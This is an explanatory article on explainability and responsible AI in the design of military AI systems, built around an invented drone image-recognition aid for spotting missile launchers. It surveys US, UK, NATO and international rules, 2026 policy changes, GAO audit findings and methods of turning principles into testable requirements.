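# Explainability and responsible AI in the design of military AI systems

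## What explainability and responsible AI mean in a military system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in imagery, sort intelligence, recommend targets and courses of action, and guide some weapons. Much of this software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and even its developers often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a usable account of why a system produced an output. Responsible AI is broader and covers the policies and practices by which a defence organisation tries to keep AI lawful, safe, accountable and fit for its purpose.

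Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, counts explainability as one ingredient of responsible AI, alongside lawfulness, reliability and the reduction of bias, and warns against confusing the two. A weapon may follow a rule that is easy to explain but unlawful. Whether a system will be explainable or responsible depends in large part on the design stage, which runs from defining the system's use to building a candidate system, before formal testing begins.

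The example throughout is the launcher aid, an invented system with invented figures. A small drone photographs a search area, and an image-recognition model draws a box around each object it classifies as a mobile missile launcher and attaches a score between 0 and 1. A human analyst at a ground station then confirms or dismisses each flag, and confirmed sightings go to a targeting staff. The aid is not connected to a weapon. Its developers trained it on a few thousand labelled photographs, most of them from desert exercises. It most often mistakes fuel tankers and truck-mounted cranes for launchers.

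### Explainability, interpretability, transparency and predictability

Writers on military AI use "explainability" and "responsible AI" loosely and sometimes interchangeably. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, deliberately defines an explanation broadly, as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Because such an explanation can be wrong or unreadable, the report adds three conditions. The intended recipient has to understand the explanation. The explanation has to reflect how the system actually reached its output. And the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence is high enough. For example, a bird species classifier given a photograph of an apple should report that it found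 no bird.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the output rather than a plausible story. Phillips and colleagues point out that faithfulness is separate from whether the decision was right. Suppose the launcher aid correctly flags a launcher and highlights the missile tube, but the concrete pad under the vehicle produced the high score. The decision is right, but the explanation is unfaithful. If the aid instead flags a crane and highlights the boom that did drive the score, the explanation is faithful and the analyst can see that the decision is wrong. Faithfulness also conflicts with readability, because a full account of the system's processing may be useful only to a specialist.

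A person can follow the workings of an interpretable model directly. An example is a checklist that flags any vehicle over a certain length with at least four axles. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that developers apply after training, such as a heatmap that colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's score. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which two heatmaps cover the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look remarkably similar, but anyone who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

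Transparency has no settled meaning. Schraagen calls a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, which makes the word a synonym for interpretable. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on the governance of military AI, the term covers explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. A narrower definition is more useful for design work, where transparency can mean the extent to which the people responsible for a system can inspect its data, design choices, test records and known limits. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends two documents to support what it calls traceability, a closely related goal. A model card describes the model's purpose and limitations, and a data card describes where the training data came from and how developers processed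 it.

A system can be transparent in this sense without being explainable. The developers of the launcher aid could provide every photograph, every line of code and every parameter (the numbers that training adjusts), and a reader still could not tell why one truck scored 0.91. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation.

Predictability is the degree to which a person can tell in advance what a system will do with a given kind of input. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements. AI should do what people expect, and do it for reasons they can understand. He illustrates the limits of predictability with a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is reliable, nobody can know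 exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers on that mission, and of a fully deterministic computer. In his view, what matters is whether people can predict the behaviour given the situation. He compares sophisticated AI to animals in combat roles, whose handlers work with them without fully understanding why they act as they do.

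A system can also be interpretable but hard to predict. If the checklist version of the launcher aid measured vehicle length from the image, a slight change in camera angle could put the same truck above the length threshold on one pass and below it on the next. People who understood the rule would still be unable to predict which trucks it would flag.

How far predictability can stand in for explanation depends on the conditions in which a system is used. William Boothby, a retired deputy director of Royal Air Force Legal Services, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic in operations with disastrous results. Wood's position is strong where a crew has long experience of a system in the conditions where it will fight. It is weaker when a learned model moves to new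 terrain, because its past good behaviour supports a prediction there only if the reasons for that behaviour still apply.

### Kinds of military system

The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomy, which is the delegation of a task to a machine, from AI, which is one way of carrying out that task. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, and several old weapons meet that definition with little or no AI. Schraagen cites the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx, automatic guns that defend ships at short range. According to Wood, such guns identify threats mainly by an aircraft's speed and heading, while anti-radiation missiles home in on emissions from radars and jammers. People can inspect the logic of these weapons, and crews learn in training the situations in which the weapons fail. For testing purposes, the department calls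 rule-based software like this "just software", and ordinary software testing applies.

Developers train image classifiers such as the launcher aid, by contrast, by showing the model many labelled examples and correcting its errors until it can label new pictures. A classifier can be accurate on average and still fail abruptly, because a very small change in the input sometimes produces a sharply different output. The Department of Defense contrasts this with aircraft. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour changes quickly near the speed of sound, so they know where to test. For most learned models, they have no theory to predict where such changes will occur, and failures may be scattered through the range of normal conditions rather than concentrated at its edges. Testers therefore have to assess average and worst-case performance separately, because the first is little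 guide to the second.

A decision-support system gives a person information or recommendations, and the person decides. It may combine classifiers with maps, databases and intelligence reports. The best-known American case is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which fuses data for commanders and speeds up targeting. Officials told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. One official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day. These figures don't measure how many recommendations were right, but they suggest that people may have little time to read an explanation.

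Language-model assistants answer questions and draft documents in ordinary prose. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's internal portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Agents carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. One such tool is meant to offer US commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). Tucker also notes continuing concern about the governance of software agents.

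People often use these models for tasks that their developers never trained them to do, so testers have to find out which tasks the models do reliably, as well as how well they do the intended one. An assistant will also write a fluent justification of its answer on request, but the fluency is no evidence that the justification accurately describes how it reached the answer. Boothby asks whether the combined output of several agents that pass work to one another can still be explained, even if each agent's part can be.

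The supplier can change too. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that in September 2026 the Defense Department was close to moving all its classified AI work away from the company Anthropic. When the model underneath a tool is replaced, test results and explanations for the old model no longer apply.

Wood argued in 2024 that explainability is irrelevant to many current and near-future autonomous weapons because they contain no AI. This is persuasive for the ship guns and radar-seeking missiles he lists, but it does not apply to learned classifiers in targeting software or language models that propose targets. US forces have been deploying both more widely since then.

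### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation on the explainability programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, sorts the recipients by their work. Developers and test specialists want fine detail that they can use to change the system. Service members and commanders want help with a decision and grounds for it afterwards. Regulators want to know whether the pattern of decisions meets policy. For the launcher aid, the needs look like this:

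| Person | Purpose | A question about the launcher aid |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Debug the model | Why does it flag fuel tankers parked on concrete? |
| Tester | Predict cases that nobody has tested | Will it work over snow, given what it relies on in desert images? |
| Operator (the analyst) | Decide on one output | Is this flag a launcher or a crane? |
| Commander | Justify relying on the system | Why did the unit act on this sighting? |
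| Lawyer or weapon reviewer | Review lawful use | In which conditions is the aid dependable enough to inform an attack? |

Testers need explanations because possible images vastly outnumber test images, so a model can pass by luck. The Department of Defense wants evidence that the model decides "for the right reasons". If a tester knows that the aid relies on the outline of the missile tube, they can reason about how it will perform in snow without testing it on every snowy scene.

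Boothby explains that lawyers review a weapon only for its intended circumstances of use, so the tests have to reproduce the kinds of data and task that the system will handle. Commanders may then assume that an issued system is lawful within the review's limits. If developers trained the launcher aid on desert scenes and a unit flies it over a port, the review does not cover that use.

An explanation that is useful to one of these people may be useless to another. The developer can study thousands of heatmaps for a week, while the analyst has seconds to look at one image. Wood argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers, which is relevant to the design of the operator's screen.

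### From concept to fielding

Development starts with a concept that sets out who will use the system, for which decision, in what conditions and with what alternatives. Designers then turn the concept into a candidate system. For a learned model, this means specifying the model, preparing the data, training, and assessing the result, usually several times. Developmental testing measures what the candidate can do and where it fails. Operational testing tries it in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. After fielding, the unit and the developers monitor the system, and whenever they retrain it they repeat some of these steps.

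Formal tests cannot make up for a poor design. The Department of Defense accepts that operational testing cannot cover all the conditions a system will face, and it wants testers involved early so that fewer problems surface late.

The usual economic argument is that a fault costs more to fix the later anyone finds it. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) estimated that, in projects such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft, a requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix while the team is still writing requirements costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation.

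The effort to fix a mistake rises less steeply in data from software alone. Page, using older records of NASA software projects, found that the average effort to correct an error often roughly doubled from one phase to the next. Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), a blog analysis of 7,000 defects from one project, dismisses claims of increases by orders of magnitude as folklore. In its fitted curve, repair time grows roughly with the square root of the distance in phases between a mistake and its discovery, so a mistake found four phases later takes only about twice as long to fix as one found in the next phase.

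None of these figures comes from machine learning, and the larger multiples are not reliable enough for budgeting a military AI project. Fixing a fault late is still likely to cost more than fixing it early, for a reason specific to learned models. If most launchers in the training photographs stood on concrete pads, for example, the model might learn to recognize the pads instead of the launchers. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. A developer who notices the problem while sorting photographs can collect different ones. If the fault appears in operational testing, the team must collect new photographs, retrain the model and repeat tests that the aid had already passed, because the effect of retraining on performance is generally unpredictable.

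### Accepting and rejecting advice

Under any design, the analyst either follows the launcher aid or overrules it, and the aid is either right or wrong. If the aid doesn't flag an image, that counts as advice that no launcher is present.

| | Analyst accepts the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance: a real launcher goes to the targeting staff | Under-reliance: the analyst dismisses a real launcher as a crane |
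| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: a fuel tanker goes forward as a launcher | Correct rejection: the analyst recognises the tanker and dismisses the flag |

Automation bias (the lower left cell) means following a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion (the upper right) means rejecting advice more than its accuracy warrants. Both terms describe a pattern over many decisions, so one mistaken acceptance doesn't establish automation bias. A careful analyst with a blurred image will sometimes be wrong. Calibrated reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If an analyst accepts the system's mistaken identification of a tanker as a launcher, the result may be a strike on civilians. If the analyst dismisses a correct identification of a launcher, the launcher may fire.

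An overall acceptance rate cannot show whether reliance is calibrated. Suppose the aid raises 100 flags, of which 80 are right. An analyst who accepts all of them makes 80 correct decisions. A second analyst knows the aid is 80 per cent accurate and so accepts 80 flags, but picks them at random. On average, that analyst accepts 64 of the right flags and rejects 4 of the wrong ones, for 68 correct decisions. The second analyst's acceptance rate matches the aid's accuracy, but the results are worse than if they had accepted every flag. To make more than 80 correct decisions, an analyst has to tell right flags from wrong ones. An explanation that makes every flag more convincing doesn't help with that, because it raises acceptance of both.

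## Which rules the designers have to meet

The rules that apply to the launcher aid depend on which country builds it and whether that country's lawyers count it as a weapon. Some are laws. Others are orders that a defence ministry gives its own staff and can change or waive. The rest are principles and declarations, which commit a government politically but can't be enforced. Most of the rules require that people understand the system, but only a few call for anyone to be able to explain its outputs.

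### The legal duty to review weapons

The oldest rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including the United Kingdom. The United States is not, but its Department of Defense has its own policy requiring legal reviews of weapons.

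Article 36 does not mention software or explanations, and each state organises its own reviews. The duty to review weapons begins with study and development, so it applies during design. It bears on explainability indirectly. The law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, so a reviewer needs to know how well a system distinguishes launchers from fuel tankers, and in which conditions. Test results provide part of this information, and explanations can help with untested conditions. However, a reviewer could approve an opaque system on test results alone without breaching the article.

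It is debatable whether the launcher aid falls under Article 36. A narrow reading of "weapon, means or method of warfare" would exclude it, since it fires nothing and an analyst checks every flag. A broader reading would include it because its flags inform decisions about whom to attack. Designers are safer assuming the broader reading, because if the lawyers decide late in the project that a review is necessary, they will want evidence that is easy to collect during design but hard to reconstruct later.

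### American principles and Directive 3000.09

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The traceability principle comes closest to explainability. It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. The methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation must be transparent and open to audit. A team could probably meet these requirements with good records and training, without making the system explainable. The words "relevant" and "appropriate" also let the department decide who must understand the system and how well.

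In May 2021, a memorandum from the deputy secretary of defense added six "tenets" of responsible AI, on matters such as governance and requirements. Neither the principles nor the tenets have the force of a regulation. Alissa Czyz directed a review of the subject for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she described the tenets as "a memo" in which the department signalled what should happen, rather than a department instruction.

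Directive 3000.09, the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, binds the Defense Department's staff. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tried to correct two common misreadings of the directive. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and it does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in department policy. An organisation that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt, as cyber weapons are.

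The department rewrote the directive in January 2023. According to Lawfare, some of its leaders had mistaken the senior review for a barrier to autonomy, and the rewrite was mainly meant to clarify. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help programmes through the process, but no major new limits on development.

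Two requirements in the 2023 text matter most to designers. The design of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must leave its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Designers must also include, where appropriate, technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can inspect, audit and explain, and an interface that trained operators readily understand. This second requirement goes further than the 2020 principle because somebody must be able to explain the technology as well as consult its records. But it sets no standard for the explanation, which may come from an engineer rather than the operator.

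The launcher aid is outside the directive as long as it has no connection to a weapon. If a later version sent confirmed sightings straight to an armed drone, the directive could apply to a model whose data and design the team had settled years before. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, which would make the launcher aid part of a weapon from the start. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, but accepts that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

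On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, so a team should check which version is in force before relying on the clauses described here. A four-year project may now span four versions, and its records should state which one each design decision was meant to satisfy. NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

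Congress may put some of this into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would make the directive's review process law and define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Liang notes has lacked a clear definition. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record its "target selection data and logic".

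Engineers could easily meet that last requirement for a ship's gun that follows written rules. It is unclear what would count as a record of a learned model's logic. A log could hold the image, the score and the model version, and possibly a heatmap, but the heatmap may not accurately show how the model reached its result. The bill's prospects were uncertain when Liang wrote, and the House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

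### British, NATO and multinational texts

A British team would work under JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI. The ministry's staff have to follow it, and it applies to suppliers through their contracts, although it is not legislation. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. Designers have to make the means of reaching that understanding an explicit part of the system.

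The British principle explicitly mentions outputs, unlike the American "traceable" principle. The 2022 policy also acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. The ministry must then be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for it. A British launcher aid could therefore use an opaque model if the team logged every flag with the analyst's verdict and the accountable officer judged that log sufficient.

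NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. One, titled "explainability and traceability", commits allies to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with review methods and verification by NATO or the member state. The title mentions explainability, but the commitment is about understanding. The principles are a political commitment among allies, and a designer will normally encounter them only through national rules.

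More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states should use methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence personnel can inspect and audit. This provision closely follows the American principle. States should also train the people who use or approve a system to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce automation bias. The declaration is unusual among these texts in connecting people's understanding of a system to how they respond to its advice.

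### How the January 2026 strategy changed responsible AI

In its 2022 implementation plan for responsible AI, the US Department of Defense argued that responsible practices would build trust, which would overcome hesitation and lead the armed forces to adopt AI faster. In January 2026, the department kept the goal of faster adoption but dropped much of this reasoning.

The strategy is a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January for the Department of War (2026), the name the Defense Department now uses. It covers responsible AI in one paragraph, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The paragraph sets two rules. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts", and it must use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.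 The memorandum mentions neither explainability nor traceability. The closest it comes is expressing hope for "interpretable results" from a project on deterrence.

The rest of the memorandum emphasizes speed. The department wants to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive non-statutory requirements. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Defense One (2026) also counted responsible AI as a blocker. This goes slightly beyond the text, which covers responsible AI in its own paragraph and does not include it in that list.

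Hegseth's reason is competition. The memorandum describes military AI as a race in which commercial models improve every day, and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech that month, quoted by NPR, he complained that the department ran on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The complaint is partly fair, because a two-year review could end up approving a model that its supplier has already withdrawn.

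The 30-day target creates a problem that the memorandum does not address, because each new model makes the old test results and explanations obsolete. If a supplier releases three models in a year, the team behind a targeting assistant has to work out what the assistant relies on after each release, or it will no longer know. If the department first paid to automate that work, it could meet its own deadline and still have the evidence.

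Benchmarks for "objectivity" as a buying criterion were due within 90 days. Dalton, a critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, called that timetable "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". The criterion makes most sense for language models, which answer questions in prose and can slant their answers. It hardly applies to the launcher aid, which answers no prompts. The aid's most likely bias is towards desert scenes, which "objectivity" in the memorandum's sense would not cover. The 2020 "equitable" principle, under which the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, is more useful here. The memorandum does not repeal that principle, but it does order the department's chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new strategy, so the older principles are less secure than they were.

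The third change affects the limits that commercial suppliers set on use. Their terms often forbid certain uses of their models, and the memorandum gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. One argument for this is that elected governments and courts should decide what armed forces may do, rather than companies through their terms of service. But a designer cannot tell from the phrase "any lawful use" which uses are lawful. For a system that fails unpredictably, that depends on how well it performs in the conditions at hand. Removing the supplier's restrictions makes the legal review and Directive 3000.09 more important, because fewer other limits remain.

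In February and March 2026, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang calls the Pentagon's response unprecedented and coercive. In June, NSPM-11 directed agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Democrats in Congress feared that the administration would use the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 to weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

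The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes for designers, and because it sits inside one department, it cannot release the United States from its obligations under international law. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for the department's programme managers, discusses the January memorandum alongside the defence act for fiscal year 2026, whose provisions are binding. The ethical principles, the tenets and the directive are all department policy, so the board seems able to waive them. That possibility is probably the strongest argument for the Senate bill.

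### What the Government Accountability Office found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, provides the most detailed public evidence on whether American projects follow the guidance. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The 2022 plan divided responsible AI into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and appointing a lead official in each part of the department, and 29 were unfinished four years later.

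The auditors surveyed ten components of the department, among them the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agents. These were the answers:

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements align with the responsible-AI tenets? | Four answered that none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
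| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Has the component set up oversight bodies in its guidance? | Nine had done so or begun to |

The first row matters most for the design stage. Developers build to requirements and testers test against them, so if no requirement reflects the tenets, a project can pass every test without anyone checking whether it is traceable. The last row looks much better, but a component can create an oversight board without changing any project's specification.

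The ten projects cannot represent all 378, and GAO does not claim that they do. Czyz told NPR that some were at an early stage, so a few of the missing requirements may have been added later. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy, so its results describe how projects followed the older policy and are not evidence of the new strategy's effects. At the time, the department still presented the older policy as the route to faster adoption.

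Two of the written answers bear directly on explainability. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the review, reports an Air Force response that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics, and a Marine Corps response that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks. A programme office cannot make a model traceable if the supplier will not disclose its training data, so the office has to negotiate for that information before it signs the contract.

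There are few central staff who might help. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten responsible-AI posts, including one for an ethicist, in the office of the chief digital and AI officer. By February 2026 three were filled, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials from four components told the auditors that, during the months without meetings, they had problems that collaboration would have helped to solve.

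GAO recommended that the department define the council's roles and how often it meets, and address the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The department agreed to both new recommendations but had implemented neither by 22 October, when only eight days had passed. The officials' forecast about the vacant posts is a better reason than that delay to doubt that the department will implement them.

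### "Responsible by Design" and statements on human control

An international commission was broadening the meaning of responsible AI while the United States was narrowing its own definition. The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023, and the commission published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The commission's members served as independent experts, so the report does not bind any government. One member, Michael Horowitz, was the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

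The commission's main idea is that developers should build ethical and legal compliance into AI from the earliest stage, and that it should also be built into the organisations using AI. Three principles follow from this. First, military AI must comply with international law. Second, developers must follow a structured process of design, development and testing, and must engineer systems so that human operators keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions. Third, institutions must support those operators with training, and with design and testing features that strengthen their understanding.

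Its five core recommendations are mostly addressed to governments:

- translate ethical and legal principles into detailed guidelines, including a definition of unlawful uses
- agree, in legally binding form, that decisions to use nuclear weapons stay under human control
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, based on training and rigorous testing
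- set up a permanent international dialogue that includes industry and civil society
- create a network of experts to help states that have less capacity

The second principle is the hardest for a designer to apply, because an engineer can give the analyst a dismiss button, a clear image and enough time, but law and command assign responsibility. If the analyst has eight seconds per flag and cannot tell a crane from a launcher, the system nominally satisfies the principle, and the analyst takes the blame for its errors. The third principle partly guards against this by requiring institutions to give operators the understanding they need to be responsible.

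Governments have made their own statements at a series of summits on responsible military AI. GC REAIM records that 58 states endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023 and 63 endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. Neither is binding. The Blueprint addresses explainability more directly than almost any other official text. It calls for relevant personnel to be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI, and for states to keep working to improve explainability. Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. The United States and China both declined to endorse it.

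Separate talks on lethal autonomous weapons continue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The negotiators' draft centres on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording is stronger than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", because control implies being able to change what the weapon does. Both requirements depend mostly on what "appropriate" means, and a design team has to decide that for its own system.

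### Which texts require explainability

In the table, "explainability" means that someone must be able to explain the system or its outputs. "Understanding or traceability" means that good records, audits and training could be enough.

| Text | Force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binds the US department, for weapons only | Explainability, where appropriate, to relevant personnel |
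| Seoul Blueprint for Action (2024) | Not binding | Explainability of outputs, to relevant personnel |
| NATO principle (2021) | Political commitment | Understanding or traceability, despite its title |
| US AI Ethical Principles (2020) | Department policy | Understanding or traceability |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Binds the UK ministry | Understanding or traceability, including of outputs |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Not binding | Understanding or traceability |
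| *Responsible by Design* (2025) | Expert recommendations | Understanding, in its guiding principles |
| US Senate draft bill (2026) | Not law when the committee approved it | Traceability: records of target selection data and logic |
| Article 36 (1977) | Law for states that are parties | Silent |
| US strategy (January 2026) | Orders within the department | Silent |

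## Turning principles into requirements that can be checked

Terms such as "traceable" and "appropriate understanding" are too vague to build to or test against, so someone has to turn them into statements of what the system must do, how testers will measure it and which result counts as a pass. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, name this translation as one of the two main challenges of designing military AI, along with choosing who takes part. Four of the ten projects in GAO's survey had not written such requirements for any of the responsible-AI tenets.

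A team first defines the intended use and its limits, then lists the undesirable outputs, which the system must never give or may give only rarely. The team traces how each output could arise and cause harm, and ranks them. Finally, it writes requirements, each with a measure, a pass mark and an owner.

### Defining the use and its limits

The main American tool for this work is the Responsible AI Toolkit, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes the toolkit's core, an assessment called SHIELD after its six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring. Most of the design work falls under "hone". The team writes requirements in operational terms, covering every situation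 it expects, then converts them into functions and then technical specifications.

For the launcher aid, the operational requirement might be to give the targeting staff dependable sightings of mobile launchers in open desert, by day, from a drone flying at between 200 and 600 metres. The functional requirements are that the aid flags vehicles and an analyst checks every flag. The technical specifications cover error rates, image resolution and speed. The same document should also state the aid's limits in terms that testers can check and a commander can follow. The team has not designed the aid for snow, ports or towns, and the aid's output may not go straight to a weapon.

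The team should also ask whether it needs AI at all. SHIELD includes a question about whether AI would achieve something another tool could not. The Department of Defense advises in its guidebook for developmental testers that AI is a design choice and should not be an explicit requirement. A requirement to "use AI to detect launchers" would rule out a simpler rule based on vehicle length and axles, which might be good enough and would be easier to explain.

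Requirements for explanations also depend on defining what the system is for. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, a team cannot usefully ask users what explanations they need until it has done this, and there is no standard practice for finding out.

### Listing undesirable outputs

Heijnen and colleagues illustrate the range of hazards with remotely activated guns that guard the gate of a base against car bombs. A human guard may misidentify a vehicle and shoot at a harmless one or let an attacker through. But the main hazard in their scenario is that the guns hit bystanders, because the base cannot keep its own personnel entirely out of the target zone. This can happen even when every identification is right, so a list of the model's errors would not include it.

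A first list for the launcher aid might be:

- it flags a fuel tanker or a crane as a launcher
- it fails to flag a launcher
- it flags a parked vehicle in one photograph and not in the next
- it gives a high score in a place unlike anything in its training data
- its explanation highlights something that did not drive the score

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer two sets of questions for extending such a list. They work at the firm Synoptix, and "left shifting" means moving analysis to an earlier stage. One set concerns the person, who may use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. The other concerns the machine:

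| Property | Question about the launcher aid |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable, for each type of vehicle and terrain? |
| Bias | Do the errors follow a pattern, such as tankers on concrete? |
| Variability | Does the same photograph always get the same score? |
| Stability | Does a small change in camera angle change the answer? |
| Uncertainty | Does the score tell the analyst how doubtful the aid is? |
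| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually or collapse at the edge of the intended conditions? |

In the toolkit, the equivalent is a set of Statements of Concern, short notes that each describe an issue, estimate its likelihood and impact, and propose mitigations. At the next stage, the CDAO expects each statement to have a method of assessment and benchmarks of success and failure. The samples in its own *Examples of Statements of Concern* don't meet that standard, since only one has a measurement, for privacy, and none has a threshold. One sample addresses the risk that developers will tell stakeholders too little about the system. A proposed mitigation is to automatically include an explanation of the system's decision in its output. A team could do that with a heatmap that misrepresents how the system reached its decision, and still close the concern.

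### Tracing causes and consequences

Once a team has its list of failures, it can trace each one back to its causes and forward to the harm. Larwood and colleagues start by drawing the tasks of the person and the machine side by side and marking each point where information passes between them. They then make each general failure in their lists specific to that exchange and trace it through the diagram.

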